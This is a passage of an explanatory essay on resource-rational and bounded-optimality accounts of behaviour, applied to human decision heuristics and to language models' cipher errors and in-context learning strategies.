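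We could avoid choosing the goal ourselves by deriving it. Lewis and Howes suggest using the method of Singh and colleagues, who searched for the reward function that gave simulated agents the highest fitness. To do this for a person, we would have to know a lot about the environments in which our ancestors lived.

Aba Szollosi and Ben Newell doubt that the mind has a fixed purpose. A cash register has one because its programmer decided what it was for, but people can invent new problems and new ways of representing old ones. Lieder and Griffiths reply that their method could also explain how people solve problems they invent, provided people learn to solve those problems efficiently. That may be true, but we would still have to find out which problem a person was trying to solve.

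The lack of a theory of utility matters a great deal for goal descriptions, because the utility function is the goal. Measuring an agent's limits may not be enough to identify what it wants. Even if we know exactly how well the mouse hears, we can't tell whether a cat lowers its utility by 90 or by 10 unless we also know how many cats there are.

### Whether learning finds the best program

Bounded optimality considers only programs that the machine can run, so Lieder and Griffiths call it "attainable by its very definition". But there is no guarantee that learning or evolution will find the best of these programs. Ma and Woodford object that an agent would have to know the statistics of its environment to recognise the best program, and no finite amount of experience can make it certain of them. If a young mouse has heard 20 rustles, there is a 12 per cent chance that none of them came from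 a cat. A mouse that set its threshold for running from such experience would run far too seldom. Natural selection can draw on the experience of many generations, but Howes and colleagues note that some strategies may be easier to evolve than others.

In response to such problems, Lieder and Griffiths also define the best heuristic given the information that a person and their ancestors have acquired. They add that deciding how long to think takes thought too, so even a resource-rational person will sometimes overthink and sometimes act on impulse. A few bad decisions therefore can't refute the theory. We have to compare how well someone's strategy works on average with how well the best available one does.

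Lieder uses reinforcement learning to find that best strategy, treating each step of thinking as an action. At any moment, a person can look up another piece of information or stop and choose with what they know. The reward is the payoff from the choice minus a penalty for looking things up. A learning algorithm can work out a policy for thinking just as it would for moving through a maze.

In one experiment, people chose between bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, and could look up what each bet paid for each colour. In a low-stakes version, no bet paid more than 25 cents, each look cost the equivalent of 1 cent, and one colour was much more likely than the others. The algorithm discovered a heuristic for this version that nobody had described before: look only at the payoffs for the most likely colour, and take the first bet that pays at least about 16 cents.

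To see why it pays to stop early, suppose the likeliest colour is certain to come up and each payoff is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 25 cents. If the best payoff so far is $a$ cents, one more look improves it on average by

$$\frac{(25-a)^2}{50}$$

This equals 1 cent when $a$ is about 18, so anyone who has found a higher payoff than that should stop looking. If the colour is uncertain, a high payoff is worth less and the stopping point is lower.

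In experiments, people used the new heuristic very often in environments where it was best. The algorithm also correctly predicted the most common heuristic in each of four environments. This is good evidence for a goal description, because the goal and the costs led to a strategy that the researchers had not already seen people use. On average, though, people's decisions were at most 88 per cent as resource-rational as they could have been. In other experiments, people who had thought too little learned to think more, and those who had thought too much learned to think less. The best strategy may therefore be a better guide to what people learn to do than to what they do at first.

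Trained networks may also fail to reach the best program they could run, because reinforcement learning can't reinforce a strategy that a network never tries. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small language model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards when it always chose the most likely next word fragment. When the original model instead chose at random according to its own probabilities, it solved the problems 23.5 per cent of the time, and every problem at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning had mainly made successful solutions more frequent, although longer training also improved the model's reasoning slightly.

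### Errors from predicting the next word

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao et al., 2023) applies rational analysis to large language models. Anderson's goal becomes the training task, his environment becomes the training text, and his computational limits become the design of the network. The main training task is to predict the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected a model to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They expected this even for tasks with only one right answer.

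One task was to decode a *shift cipher*, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places through the alphabet. Suppose a model's decoding is unreliable, and the evidence from the cipher favours the right word over a similar one by 10 to 1. If the wrong word is 100 times as likely to appear in that sentence, Bayes' rule makes it the better guess, also by 10 to 1. This guess would usually be right in ordinary text, but it is wrong in a test where someone has deliberately chosen an unlikely word.

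The table gives some results for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

| Task | Easier condition | Accuracy | Harder condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Likely answer | 51% | Unlikely answer | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Likely answer | 97% | Unlikely answer | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common version | 42% | Rare version | 23% |
| Encoding in a cipher | Likely input | 21% | Unlikely input | 11% |

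GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, which is common on the internet. When the shift was 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

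McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, a newer model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks, but differences reappeared when the researchers made some of the tasks harder. It was almost always right when forming acronyms from either first or second letters, but it used far more word fragments in its reasoning for second letters. McCoy and colleagues conclude that we have to consider every kind of training a model has had.

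A human codebreaker who knew English well would probably also find ordinary sentences easier, so next-word prediction isn't the only possible explanation for the effect of likely answers. The effect of rare tasks may be stronger evidence for this explanation, since shifting letters by 12 places is no more complicated than shifting them by 13. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) also finds that language models did worse than simple statistical models on newly invented language tasks, so these tasks can't have been hard for every kind of system.

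Failures on rare ciphers also don't necessarily show a fixed limit of the network. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a way of generating better instructions for a task and reports that it helped most with the less common shifts. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure a model's preferences among shifts separately, by asking it to name the shift behind strings of random letters. Because the strings contain no message, all 26 shifts are equally plausible, and any consistent preference must come from the model. We would then not have to guess the model's prior from the errors we wanted to explain.

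McCoy and colleagues predicted which conditions would be harder, but they didn't derive the figures of 51 and 13 per cent. Their results show that a description of what training favoured can predict the direction of a model's errors on tasks that look quite unlike its training. The results don't show that a model wants to produce likely text, just as earning a high reward doesn't show that a policy wants the reward.

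### Predicting a network without reading its weights

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) predicted the probabilities of a network's individual answers. They studied *in-context learning*, in which a model learns from examples in its input while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on three kinds of problem. In one, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next ball. During training, every sequence of balls comes from one of $D$ urns.

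A network could solve this problem in two ways. A *memorising predictor* infers which training urn the balls probably came from. A *generalising predictor* allows for any mixture of balls and bases its prediction on the colours drawn so far. Suppose there were two training urns, one 80 per cent red and the other 20 per cent red, and we draw 52 red balls and 48 blue ones from a new urn. The memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the first training urn, so it gives red a probability of about 80 per cent. The generalising predictor gives red a probability of 52 per cent.

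The memorising predictor does better on the training urns, so it may seem odd that networks often generalise first and memorise later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by supposing that networks also favour simple solutions. A list of many urns takes more room to describe than a rule for counting balls. After $N$ steps of training, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

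where $\Delta L$ is the advantage of the memorising predictor in average loss, a measure of prediction error, on the training problems. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data for each as far as they could. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the network and the problem. The predicted answer is an average of the two predictors' answers, with a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on memorising.

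As an invented example, let $\alpha$ be ½, let $\gamma\Delta L$ be 0.1 and let the whole complexity term be 10.

| Steps of training | Log-odds of memorising | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 22,500 | 5 | 99.3% |

If adding urns doubled the complexity term and left $\gamma\Delta L$ unchanged, the network would need 40,000 steps to reach the halfway point. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that the time before a network switched to memorising would grow faster than the number of tasks, and found that it did.

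Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to the networks' answers for some combinations of $N$ and $D$, then predicted the answers for others. They never used the networks' weights. Averaged over many variations in the networks and problems, the predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.97 in a line-fitting problem and an agreement rate of 0.92 with the networks' answers in a classification problem. In the urn problem, the rank correlation was 0.97. They also report that the predictions depended on both assumptions about limits, that networks favour simple solutions and that evidence accumulates more and more slowly during training.

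This is a strong result for describing a policy by what shaped it. We need only the training problems, the two predictors and three constants, instead of a separate table of probabilities for each stage of training, and we can predict stages that we didn't use to fit the constants. The objection about flexibility still partly applies, because the constants were fitted to the networks' answers. For example, wider networks memorised more, and the researchers accounted for this with a smaller fitted value of $\beta$. But three constants can't fit every possible pattern across so many stages and problems.

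Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that two predictors account for most of what these networks do, and that they tested their formula only on sequences from the training problems. Larger models may have many more strategies, which may affect one another. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a task in which in-context learning appears and later gives way to a strategy that combines the context with information stored in the weights. The researchers found that the two strategies compete but can also help each other develop, which may be why in-context learning appears at all. A formula that compares strategies only by their loss and complexity leaves out this help. To predict when such a network will switch strategies, we would also need to know how learning one strategy makes the other easier to learn.
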